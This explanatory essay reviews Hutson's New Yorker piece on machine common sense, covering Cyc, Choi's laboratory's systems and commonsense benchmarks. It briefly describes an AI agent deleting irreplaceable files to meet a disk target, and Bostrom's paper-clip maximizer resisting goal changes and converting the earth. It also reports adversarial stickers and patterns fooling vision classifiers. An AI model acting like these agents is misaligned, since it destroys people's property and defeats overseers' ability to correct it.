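# Matthew Hutson's New Yorker Essay "Can Computers Learn Common Sense?"

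## What does the essay argue?

Matthew Hutson's essay "Can Computers Learn Common Sense?", published in The New Yorker on 5 April 2022, is about the long effort to give computers the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, so Hutson was writing just before most people first used a language model, a program that can write and answer questions because it was trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hutson is a freelance science writer in New York who, according to proto.life, covers psychology and artificial intelligence for several magazines. He has degrees in cognitive neuroscience and science writing and, according to Fundación Bankinter's short profile *Matthew Hutson*, wrote a thesis at MIT on AI and creativity.

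The essay opens at a conference talk by Yejin Choi, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Choi showed the audience the headline "CHEESEBURGER STABBING". People assume at once that somebody stabbed somebody else in a quarrel over a cheeseburger, though the headline mentions neither a person nor a quarrel. The words could also mean that someone stabbed a cheeseburger, or that a cheeseburger stabbed a person or another cheeseburger.

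Choi used the example in talks from March 2017 to May 2018. In the slides for a later lecture, *Commonsense AI* (2021), she spells out the knowledge a reader needs to understand it, which is both physical (a burger can't be used as a blade) and social (stabbing a person is bad, and therefore news). She also gave the headline to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had introduced in 2020. In one continuation, a man stabs a cheeseburger and then himself; he goes to the hospital and the cheeseburger goes to the morgue. In another, police arrest a man for stabbing someone with a cheeseburger "in a fight over ketchup". The second failure is more interesting because it is nearly right. The fight, the ketchup and the arrest all belong in such a story, but a cheeseburger can't be used to stab someone.

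Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and customs that most people have and seldom state, together with the ability to use it. In *How to Advance Commonsense Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Birchard (2019), Choi gives the example that anyone who has left the fridge door open can predict what will happen to the food.

Hutson argues that common sense matters because of corner cases, which are situations that a system's designers did not foresee or its training data did not cover. A program that runs on fixed rules or learned associations can do very well at chess, where the rules determine what may happen next. Outside such a domain, it meets things that no rule covers and no training example resembles. People handle these with common sense, which the program lacks. Hutson imagines a robot at a carnival that looks into a fun-house mirror and wonders whether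 its body has changed shape. Less fanciful surprises are common in ordinary life, so a machine that works among people will keep running into them.

### The safety motive

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute when Hutson interviewed him, became interested in common sense because he was worried about safety. Under Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from a 1942 story, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In 1994 Etzioni and a colleague tried to turn the law into something a program could follow. In Hutson's account, the attempt failed because computers have no notion of harm.

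The paper is more optimistic than that. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they defined two kinds of constraint. Here W₀ is the state of the world at the start, Wⱼ is its state after the j-th of n actions, and C is a condition that someone wants protected.

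- *dont-disturb(C)*: wherever C is true in W₀, it must be true in every Wⱼ.
- *restore(C)*: wherever C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, at the end of the plan, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

A *dont-disturb* constraint always overrides a human order, and a human order always overrides a *restore* constraint. The agent will therefore refuse to destroy the files, but it will leave a mess if tidying up conflicts with its instructions. Neither constraint requires the agent to repair damage it found on arrival.

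For the disk example, C might be "this file is on tape or it still exists". Deleting an unarchived file makes C false. The planner detects this before it adds the deletion to its plan, and it can then either archive the file first or leave it undeleted. Weld and Etzioni showed that this checking takes little computation.

The method does not supply C. A person has to write down that losing an unarchived file is bad, and then do the same for every other bad thing. In that sense, Hutson's summary is fair. The agent protects whatever is on its list without understanding why it is there. The paper also assumes that the agent has complete information and that nothing else changes its world. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that making an omelet means breaking eggs, and that their constraints could not settle how many. They thought the second half of Asimov's law, the part about inaction, was even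 harder, since an agent that followed it might spend all its time looking for dangers to avert and do no useful work.

Hutson's other safety example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth and then growing stretches of space into paper-clip factories. Hutson treats this behavior as a lack of moral common sense.

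The paper-clip example fits Hutson's argument less well than the deleted files do. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom" and social skills. Such a machine would know that people do not want to become paper clips, but it would have no motive to act on that knowledge, and common sense alone would not give it one. The disk-cleaning agent would spare the files if somebody told it that they mattered, so common sense would help a great deal there.

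Machines can also go wrong earlier, in perception. Hutson describes a vision system that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after researchers put a few stickers on it, and a classifier that labeled a 3-D-printed turtle a rifle because its surface pattern had been altered. The pattern would not fool a person who knows what turtles and rifles are. These corner cases were made deliberately, so they are weak evidence of how often a vision system errs on an ordinary road. But they show that a system can label thousands of pictures correctly without using the features a person would use.

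Governments had begun to share these worries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, put $70 million over four years into a program called Machine Common Sense. Some of the work was "infant-inspired", modeled on how babies come to understand objects, places and other people well before they can talk.

### Three routes to common sense

Hutson argues that people acquire common sense by being "multifaceted learners" who experiment, read, listen, reason, and watch other people make mistakes. AI systems have tended to rely on one of these methods and ignore the others, and Hutson discusses three such approaches.

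The oldest approach is to write the knowledge down. Researchers compose axioms, which are rules about the world in formal logic, and a program draws conclusions from them. Cyc, begun in 1984, is the leading example. Choi thinks this approach cannot give computers common sense. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022), she argues that formal logic nearly always assumes someone will provide the full set of variables and rules in advance, but "There is no such oracle." She thinks attaching probabilities to the rules does not solve the problem, because a small set of rules would still cover only a small part of life.

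Most researchers in 2022 preferred to let programs learn from text and, increasingly, from video. The famous example was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from roughly 500 billion tokens (pieces of words). It wrote one word at a time, and its paragraphs were often remarkably coherent. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had shown that a program can write coherently without making sense. As Quanta Magazine (2020) reported, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, asked GPT-2 what you typically start when you drop matches on kindling and logs in a fireplace. One of its answers was "ick". Choi's laboratory took existing language models and trained them further on everyday causes and effects.

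Another approach uses simulated worlds, in which a program moves about, handles virtual objects and learns from what happens. The argument for this approach is that language develops late. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist who studies language, told Communications of the ACM that "you can have common sense without any ability to speak language". She had begun to build systems that first learn about things in a virtual world and then learn the words for them.

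Choi disagrees, at least about the emphasis. She argues that only natural language is rich enough to express the endless variety of everyday inferences, and her slides list the argument that a dog or a baby has common sense without language among the popular beliefs she wants to question. So researchers could accept Hutson's view that machines learn too narrowly and still disagree about which kind of learning to add next.

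### Hutson's Codenames program

Hutson tried the text-based approach himself by writing a program to play the board game Codenames. According to Axios' *Word games show AI's limitations*, two teams face a board of 25 words, and on each turn one player offers a single-word clue that should lead teammates to as many of their own team's words as possible. Researchers like the game because a good clue depends on how another person will interpret it. In *Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings*, Koyyalagunta, Sun and colleagues (2021) used it to study common sense in machines.

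His program relied on co-occurrence, or how often words appear near one another in text. If a candidate clue often appears near two of the team's words, it is probably related to both. Hobbyists usually do this with word vectors, which represent each word as a long list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The program measures the angle between two lists, and a smaller angle means the words are closer. The programming notebook *Automatically finding Codenames clues with GloVe vectors* gives some results. The nearest neighbors of "scuba" include "diving" and "snorkel", while those of "sock" include "yarn", "shoe" and "fetish". All three appear near "sock" in text for very different reasons, which the measure does not capture.

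Some of the clues Hutson's program offered worked, such as "wife", and others failed, such as "plant". Other amateurs had similar results. Axios describes a bot that surprised even the astrophysicist who had programmed it by linking "undertaker" and "match" with "Wrestlemania".

The same calculation produced "wife," which looks like insight into people, and "plant," so it is easy to read too much into the good clues. The program measures how strongly two words go together in print, which doesn't show whether the other player will see the connection. Human players judge that by drawing on what they know of a friend or a sibling. One home-made program proves little about GPT-3, a far more capable system, but it clearly illustrates how a program can seem sensible on one turn and baffling on the next without any internal change.

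### Reservations

Formal tests have the same problem. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Hutson warns that a high score can mislead when a program has found a shortcut to the answers. His examples include Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and TuringAdvice, which asks for useful advice on real people's problems.

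Hutson also has doubts about the text that machines learn from. People write about inhaling more than exhaling, though they do both equally often. Researchers call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them reporting bias. It is a particular problem for common sense, which consists largely of things nobody bothers to say. Choi told Birchard that people never remark "My house is bigger than me", and that a machine will struggle to learn from text that a bicycle lock is a better tool than a teddy bear for breaking a window, since writers do not compare the two. Adding more text of the same kind adds more of what people already mention, but won't necessarily fill the gap at the same rate.

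A further problem is that what people do write down includes their prejudices. A program that learns what is normal from the web also learns what people who write on the web think of women, foreigners and the poor. Choi acknowledged that Delphi, her laboratory's experiment in moral judgment, had exposed "unfiltered bias and harms" in neural models.

The last reservation is that common sense may include acting on what one knows, according to one view Hutson reports. Someone who can explain why it is foolish to text while driving, but does it anyway, lacks common sense in the ordinary sense of the phrase. By that standard, a question-and-answer test measures at best half of common sense, and a language model that only produces text has had little chance to demonstrate the other half, sensible action. The paper-clip maximizer is another example, because it has ample knowledge but does not act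 sensibly.

Etzioni replies that a program could surpass people. He has a point, since people don't always act on what they know, as the texting driver shows. A machine that dependably acted on ordinary knowledge would do better than many of us without knowing anything we don't. Hutson is more guarded, concluding that the gap between human and machine common sense "remains substantial", though it is closing.

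### Reception

There is little documented response to the essay. NextDraft recommended it on 6 April 2022, commenting that it might be better to help more human beings learn common sense. Choi lists it among the press features on her home page. The only notable scholarly citation is in a survey by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), co-written by Marcus and other veterans of the subject. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* cites Hutson as a sign that common sense had become "a hot buzzword" in the popular press, but does not discuss his argument. It adds that common sense research was nevertheless a rapidly shrinking fraction of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing so much faster, and that almost all successful applications avoided the problem.

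## How did Cyc and Choi's laboratory try to build common sense?

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because two of his earlier programs had stopped making discoveries. The Automated Mathematician, which he wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers but got no further than elementary arithmetic. EURISKO could also invent new rules of thumb, and it helped Lenat win a tournament of simulated space battles in 1981, but it too stopped finding anything new. Lenat decided that people keep having ideas because they know a vast number of ordinary things and can draw analogies between them. He thought a machine would need the same knowledge, which people would have to type in.

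The expert systems of the day, which applied specialists' rules to one narrow field, had a related weakness. A medical system could diagnose a rusty car with measles if the user reported reddish spots. According to Cycorp's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine*, Lenat thought that computers needed to be told facts such as that rain makes you wet and that parents are older than their children, and that faster chips and bigger memories would not help.

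Lenat wrote such things down as axioms. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls this "a very classic approach", one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognized. Wolfram thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Millions of statements can combine in far more ways than any computer can try. Lenat later told Communications of the ACM that his team had found about 1,000 ways to speed up the search.

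Hutson's essay illustrates how axioms combine with a driverless car whose bumper hits somebody's leg. It gives three axioms: owning something means owning its parts, hard things can damage soft things, and flesh is softer than metal. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. You own the car, and the bumper is part of the car. Owning something means owning its parts, so you own the bumper.
2. The bumper is metal and the leg is flesh. Flesh is softer than metal, so the leg is softer than the bumper.
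3. The bumper hit the leg, and hard things can damage soft things, so the bumper may have hurt the leg.
4. You are therefore responsible for the hurt.

The first three steps follow from the axioms and a few plain facts about cars and legs, but the last needs another axiom, that owners are responsible for the damage their property does. That axiom has exceptions (a thief may have been using the car). Cyc handles exceptions by marking most statements as true only by default, so a bird can fly until somebody adds that it is a penguin. This still depends on people to supply the information. The three axioms also don't deal with plastic, and many modern bumpers have plastic covers.

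Anyone can inspect Cyc's chain of reasoning and find the faulty step, which is hard to do with a language model. But reasoning about even a minor traffic accident requires many axioms, and people have to think of them all.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million handmade axioms, covering some 100,000 general concepts. He expected that Cyc would soon know enough to learn the rest by reading. He kept pushing the date back, and in 2001 he predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007. It eventually reached about 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 an assertion. The total includes both particular facts and general rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the examples that Isaac Newton is dead and that a person cannot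 throw an apple into space. By then Lenat was speaking of the "doneness" of Cyc, and a company called Lucid had begun to sell it.

### Did Cyc fail?

Hutson concedes that Cycorp's products are "shrouded in secrecy", but one customer, Stephen DeAngelis, told him the software can be powerful. DeAngelis runs Enterra Solutions, a firm that advises manufacturers and retailers. He said, for example, that Cyc has enough knowledge of flavors to work out that a tomato, though a fruit, does not belong in a fruit salad. This is thin evidence, because a table with a column for sweetness would also keep tomatoes out of fruit salad, and an outsider cannot tell which of the two Enterra was paying for. Choi made the same complaint to Communications of the ACM, saying that other researchers cannot easily assess Cyc because it is proprietary.

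Yuxi Liu gave the harshest assessment in April 2025 in *Cyc*, an essay that Liu calls an obituary. Liu concludes that Cyc "has failed to reach intellectual maturity, and may never", and that it shows no evidence of general intelligence. Its known commercial uses are ordinary expert-system and database work, of a kind that IBM and Oracle also sell. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base publicly as OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017.

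Gary Marcus, the critic of AI hype who asked GPT-2 about kindling, judges Cyc more kindly. In an obituary for Lenat, who died in 2023, he calls Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" and points out that the company was still in business after almost 40 years, which is true of very few AI companies. Marcus was working with Lenat on a paper at the time, so he was not a neutral judge, and the company's survival shows that it had customers, not that it had built common sense. He also cites stronger evidence from Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University. Forbus's group had used Cyc's representations for decades, so Cyc did have some scientific use outside the company, and Forbus considered it still the most advanced knowledge base in the range of thoughts it could express.

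Marcus mainly argues that Lenat chose the right goal, common sense, but didn't reach it. He writes that Lenat "picked the critical mountain that we still must cross", and grants that "we will need a different path". Liu could accept most of this. Cyc failed by the standard Lenat set in the 1980s, which was a machine that reads and learns by itself, but that failure doesn't settle whether machines ought to represent common sense explicitly.

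Lenat tried to keep that question open in his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which he and Marcus published on 31 July 2023, about a month before Lenat died. Marcus describes it as partly a review of Cyc and partly a call for reconciliation between the symbolic tradition and large language models. Cyc would check a language model's statements against Cyc's axioms, reject the false ones and show its reasons, while the language model would propose new axioms so that people wouldn't have to type them in. This division of labor is sensible, but it assumes that Cyc holds the relevant axioms and that a program can translate loose English into exact logic without losing the meaning. The second assumption is close to the problem that had held Cyc back.

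### Choi's case for language

Choi thinks translating common sense into logic is a mistake. She told Communications of the ACM that ordinary language is "far more expressive" than anything researchers can write in logic. Suppose Alex makes Chris wait. Most people will say Alex seems rude, careless, or perhaps just very busy. That takes a few words in English, but to express it in logic, someone must first define rudeness and carelessness, then write rules connecting them to waiting, and then handle exceptions, such as Alex being stuck in an elevator.

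Choi also argued that sentences are more practical than Cyc's formulas, which few people can read, let alone correct. Because anybody can read a sentence, she could hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, where Lenat had needed trained logicians.

Choi gave up the ability to prove conclusions. A sentence such as "Alex is seen as rude" has no fixed logical form, so a program can't chain it to forty others and guarantee the result. Choi bet that this guarantee matters less than it seems to, because most everyday inferences are short and only probably true anyway.

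### Symbolic knowledge distillation

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), the source of the essay's most striking number, put this bet into practice by having GPT-3, rather than people, write down common sense. In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the output of a large teacher model. Here the teacher's knowledge was also written as text that people could read and check.

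The text followed the format of ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements that crowdworkers had written. Each statement has an event, a relation and an inference. For example, if X starts running, then as a result X gets in shape, and if X learns to type fast, then X needed to have taken typing lessons. West and colleagues used seven relations about causes and effects: what X intended, what X needed beforehand, what X wants next, how X feels, what X does as a result, how others see X, and what might prevent the event.

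West and colleagues began with 100 good events from ATOMIC. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 ten of these, picked at random, and asked for more, which produced 165,000 different events, compared with ATOMIC's 6,200. They then asked for ten inferences for every event and relation, using prompts that made the relation clear, such as "For this to happen, X needed to". Replacing "X" with ordinary names improved the results, which is why the essay's examples feature Lindsay, Alex and Chris. After they removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million statements remained. They put the cost at about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per statement, compared with roughly six cents for a human-written one. Cyc's assertions are different because they can be used in long deductions, but at $7 each they cost several thousand times as much.

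GPT-3 could therefore easily produce many statements, but their quality was a problem. Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample of GPT-3's statements, compared with 86.8% of ATOMIC's. One of GPT-3's bad statements was that X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.

To remove these, the team collected human judgments on 10,000 of the statements and trained a second, much smaller language model, the critic, to predict them. Filtering amounts to replacing GPT-3 with a stricter teacher:

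P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) · A(x)

Here x is a statement, P_GPT-3 is the probability that GPT-3 writes it in response to the prompt, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the statement and 0 if it does not. A rejected statement gets probability zero, and the rest keep their relative odds. The team could adjust the critic's threshold. Throwing out the worst fifth of the statements raised acceptance to 88.4%, above that of the human-written collection. Keeping only 2.5 million statements, still four times as many as people had written, raised it to 96.4%.

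The proportion of clearly distinct statements rose from 68% to 80% after filtering, though so strict a critic might be expected to leave only bland ones. West and colleagues were surprised and suggest that GPT-3's mistakes may tend to share the same few sentence patterns.

Finally, they trained the student, a version of GPT-2 about 100 times smaller than the largest GPT-3, on what was left. They tested it on 1,000 event-relation pairs from a part of ATOMIC they had kept out of its training, and raters again judged the answers.

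| Model | Inferences that raters accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, without further training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| Small model trained on GPT-3's unfiltered statements | 78.4% |
| Small model trained on human-written statements | 81.5% |
| Small model trained on the strictly filtered statements | 87.5% |

The essay's "eighty-eight per cent" is the last of these figures, rounded up. It is the share of one small model's short inferences, about seven kinds of cause and effect, that human raters found acceptable. It does not measure how much of human common sense a machine had, or how many everyday situations it could handle. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and bland answers such as "X feels happy" can often be acceptable without being insightful.

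The teacher that the student outscored was apparently Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. The largest version wrote the events, but having it write 12 million inferences would have cost too much, so Curie wrote those, and West and colleagues produced the teacher's 73.3% by the same method. The improvement from filtering is more convincing, because the student's architecture stayed the same and only its training text changed.

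The result also bears on reporting bias. People rarely write down statements like ATOMIC's, yet GPT-3 could produce them when asked in the right way. A language model evidently learns some of what its training text omits. But people had to tell it which of its guesses were silly, and 10,000 such judgments helped more than another few million raw statements would have.

Training a small model on a larger one's filtered output has since become routine, but the specialized commonsense model has fared worse because general models now answer commonsense questions directly. West and colleagues said that physical common sense and knowledge about time would need further work.

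### Putting logic back in

Choi's laboratory still used some logic. When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate procedure, the decoder, chooses among them. NeuroLogic decoding lets a person add logical conditions to that choice without retraining the model. For the cheeseburger headline, a person might require the sentence to contain "cheeseburger" and either "stabbed" or "stabbing". The decoder builds several sentences at once and gives priority to those that are probable and making progress toward meeting the conditions.

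Hutson quotes two of the results, "He was stabbed in the neck with a cheeseburger fork" and "He stabbed a cheeseburger delivery man in the face." There is no such thing as a cheeseburger fork, but a fork can stab someone, so the first sentence is more plausible than GPT-3's, in which the cheeseburger itself was the weapon. Two selected examples don't show how often the method works, though, and the conditions control only which words appear, so whether a sentence makes sense still depends on the model. Developers now use constrained decoding mainly to make a model's output fit a fixed format that another program can read.

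### Learning from video and from a simulated house

The essay also describes, without naming it, MERLOT Reserve, a system from Choi's laboratory that learned from captioned videos and then answered questions about film stills. In *MERLOT RESERVE*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million YouTube videos by hiding snippets of speech or sound and having it pick the missing snippet out of many candidates. In one clip, the hidden sound was popcorn popping more and more slowly, so the model needed some idea of how popcorn cooks to find the match.

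They then trained MERLOT Reserve further on a benchmark from *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark has 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes. For each question, a model chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons. It gets credit only if both are right, so random guessing yields 6.25%. MERLOT Reserve scored 72.0%, as Hutson reports. People score 85.0% according to the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard, one percentage point below the 86% he gives.

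Hutson's description of the test is more misleading than the figure. He writes that the system "said" one man was telling the waitress who had ordered the pancakes and, when asked to explain, "said" that she might not know whose order was whose. But crowdworkers wrote both sentences, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues print as answer options in their own example. The system only had to select them, which is still an achievement but is easier than thinking of a good explanation.

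MERLOT Reserve did not stay near the top for long. In July 2024 an anonymous entry on the leaderboard reached 85.0%, level with people.

*PIGLeT* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) learned more like a child. The team used THOR, a simulated house in which a virtual robot can slice an apple, heat a pan or throw a vase. THOR describes every object by 42 attributes, such as temperature, size and whether it is broken. The team recorded 280,000 events in which something changed, and trained a small network to predict each object's new attributes from its old ones and the action. They then connected the network to a language model, using only 500 events that people had described in English.

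Given a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase", PIGLeT predicted every attribute of an object correctly 81.1% of the time. T5-11B, a text-trained model about 100 times larger, scored 64.2%. The gap was largest for objects that had not appeared in the English examples, where PIGLeT scored 80.2% and T5 59.1%. This is good evidence that a model can learn things about the physical world from practice in a simulated one that it does not learn from a few hundred sentences.

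The comparison with GPT-3 is less informative. GPT-3 scored 22.4%, below the 25.5% that a program gets by predicting that nothing ever changes. But GPT-3 saw only a handful of examples in its prompt, and a single error in its list of attributes made the whole answer wrong, so the test measured keeping track of attributes as well as understanding physics. On the single question of whether an object ended up broken, GPT-3 was right 94.7% of the time, almost exactly the same as the program that predicts no change.

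PIGLeT was trained in the simulator THOR and afterwards predicted the outcome of each instruction itself. Hutson writes instead that a virtual robot tries out each instruction in THOR and reports back, but a system that had to run the experiment every time would not have learned to predict the result. PIGLeT had learned only about one house. "You can't burn the house, you can't go to the supermarket," Choi said. The Allen Institute later built ProcTHOR, a tool that generates thousands of such houses for training virtual robots.

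### Delphi

Delphi was the laboratory's attempt at moral common sense. The team collected short descriptions of actions and crowdworkers' judgments of them, then trained a language model to predict the judgment from the description. In Hutson's account, Delphi could pick the more acceptable of two actions, and it reached the commonsense conclusion 78% of the time. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and detonating a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. It also rated stabbing someone "with" a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over" a cheeseburger, which is sensible because the first would cause less injury.

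The researchers then put Delphi online, and more than a million people sent it questions. One asked whether it was OK "to do genocide if it makes me very, very happy". Delphi's answer was yes, probably because making someone happy usually counts in an action's favor in everyday judgments, and few crowdworkers had reason to specify that this doesn't apply to genocide. The bear and bomb examples suggest that Delphi could weigh harms against benefits to some extent, but a cheerful phrase was enough to produce a badly wrong answer. The 78% score doesn't reflect this problem, because it counts a mistake about table manners the same as a mistake about genocide.

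The team improved the system and strengthened its disclaimer. Critics had a more fundamental objection, that an average of people's opinions is not ethics, and better accuracy would not resolve it. A Delphi trained on the majority view in a slaveholding society would have approved of slavery and scored well for it. The method cannot distinguish a moral truth from a widespread prejudice, and it hides the disagreement among the people whose answers it pools.

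The researchers replied that they meant Delphi to describe people's judgments, not to be an authority. This meets part of the objection, because a machine that works among people needs to be able to predict what will appall them, whatever the true theory of ethics is. But Delphi phrased its answers as verdicts, and a person who asks whether something is OK and reads "It's OK" will not take that for a survey result. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is more careful. It presents Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States, and it acknowledges the system's limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. It also tests a hybrid in which explicit moral principles, which somebody again has to write down, constrain the learned judgments.

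## Did the tests in the essay measure common sense?

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing tests are hard to judge, and some weak chatbots had "won" them, so Levesque wanted short questions with definite answers. His best-known question asks what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase if "small" replaces "large".

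The New Yorker prints only one sentence of this pair, but the test depends on having both. A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase in either sentence, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any other rule that ignores the changed word will also give the same answer to both sentences, so it will score 50% on average. To do better, a program has to make some use of the difference between "large" and "small".

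Levesque set further conditions. The two sentences may differ in only a word or two, and each must contain two noun phrases and a pronoun. The meaning of a single word must not settle what the pronoun refers to, which rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. Simple word association must not settle it either. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print. Both sentences must also sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader never notices the ambiguity. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern believed that statistics from large bodies of text would not easily yield the answers.

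Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the schemas, at a rate of about three an hour. Many promising ideas failed. He tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", but people speak of foolish mistakes much more often than of foolish books. The standard collection has 273 sentences, and people got 92% of a large part of it right in one trial. Kocijan and colleagues report that a later check found 37 sentences that broke the rules because word association could solve them, including one in which a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired.

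### From coin flips to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Because schemas were hard to write, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems from sources such as children's books, without the paired sentences. The best of the six entries scored 58%. According to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the second round never took place. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) notes that the top team's method scored only 52.8% on the real schemas.

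Their review also describes a logic program that had the same trouble as Cyc. It solved 240 of 285 schemas when a person supplied the background knowledge and translated the sentences, but only 120 when it had to do both by itself.

Language models then outscored all other methods. The table gives scores on the 273 sentences. Fine-tuning means training a general model further on examples of one task, here pronoun problems.

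| System | Year | Fine-tuned? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and web searches | 2018 | No | 57.1% |
| Purpose-built language model | 2018 | No | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
| BERT, a Google language model | May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, an improved BERT | November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

Hutson's recollection that the best systems were doing about as well as coin flips when he first spoke to Levesque, in 2019, isn't right for the original collection. In 2018 a program had scored 63.7% on it, or 174 correct answers out of 273, which coin flips would almost never achieve. The recollection does have some basis, because the 2016 contest was still the only official one, and on a version of the challenge inside a popular set of language tests, no system had beaten the strategy of always giving the most common answer. Kocijan's *A Surprisingly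 Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), the source of the 72.5%, describes the first model to do so. By the end of 2019, the recollection was out of date for every version.

### WinoGrande

Choi's laboratory suspected that the high scores overstated the machines' common sense. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, set out to build a much larger set of questions with fewer unintended clues to the answers. They paid crowdworkers 40 cents per pair of sentences and had each worker take a word from a random how-to article, because people otherwise kept writing similar problems. Other workers then checked the 77,000 questions and kept 53,000.

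A person reading one question can't see a pattern that runs through thousands of them, so the team wrote a filtering algorithm called AFLite. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems and discard them. Use the resulting model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Pick 10,000 problems at random and train a very simple classifier to predict the right answer from the embeddings. Let it guess the answers to the rest. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
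3. Give each problem *e* a score: score(*e*) = correct guesses about *e* ÷ all guesses about *e*.
4. Delete the 500 highest-scoring problems, as long as each scores at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 problems or when no more than 10,000 are left.

The idea is that a problem must contain a giveaway if such a simple classifier can solve it. One deleted pair says that William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was weak in one sentence and strong in the other. A program can match the negative word "weak" with the negative description "beginner", and "strong" with "advanced".

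This example also raises a doubt about the method, because knowing that weak climbers stick to beginner walls is arguably common sense. RoBERTa had already been trained on 5,000 similar problems, so its embeddings may reflect real knowledge as well as accidental patterns. AFLite removes the problems that these embeddings make easy, without distinguishing between the two.

Only 12,282 problems passed the AFLite filter. Hutson's figure of 44,000 includes about 31,000 that AFLite rejected, which the team released as extra training material. People scored 94.0% on the filtered test. The best system, again RoBERTa, scored 79.1% after training on all the available problems and 59.4% after training on 800. Training on these problems also produced the 90.1% on Levesque's original challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues took that score partly as a warning that the older test was too easy.

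The gap soon closed. In 2021 UNICORN, another Allen Institute system, reached 91%, the "about ninety per cent" in the essay. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that this score meant much, and they found serious flaws in the questions. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something was square, so the answer is already in the sentence. AFLite also often deleted only one question from a pair. By the Kocijan team's count, 56% of the questions left after filtering had no partner, so they lacked the protection against simple rules that Levesque's design had provided.

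### Answering without the question

Hutson writes that researchers at the Allen Institute and elsewhere found that models could answer three-choice questions correctly two times out of three "without even reading them". He doesn't name the study, but his description fits *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018).

Each question in that study has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, might be true, or is definitely false. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false. Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypothesis. It still chose the right label 67.0% of the time on one large collection, where always choosing the most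 common label scores 34.3%. On a second, more varied collection, it was right about 53% of the time.

It could do this because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. To make a false statement, they often added "not" or "nobody". To make one that might be true, they added a purpose, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For true ones, they replaced specific words with general ones. These are annotation artifacts, accidental patterns in a test's wording that give away the answer. The team measured them with pointwise mutual information:

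PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

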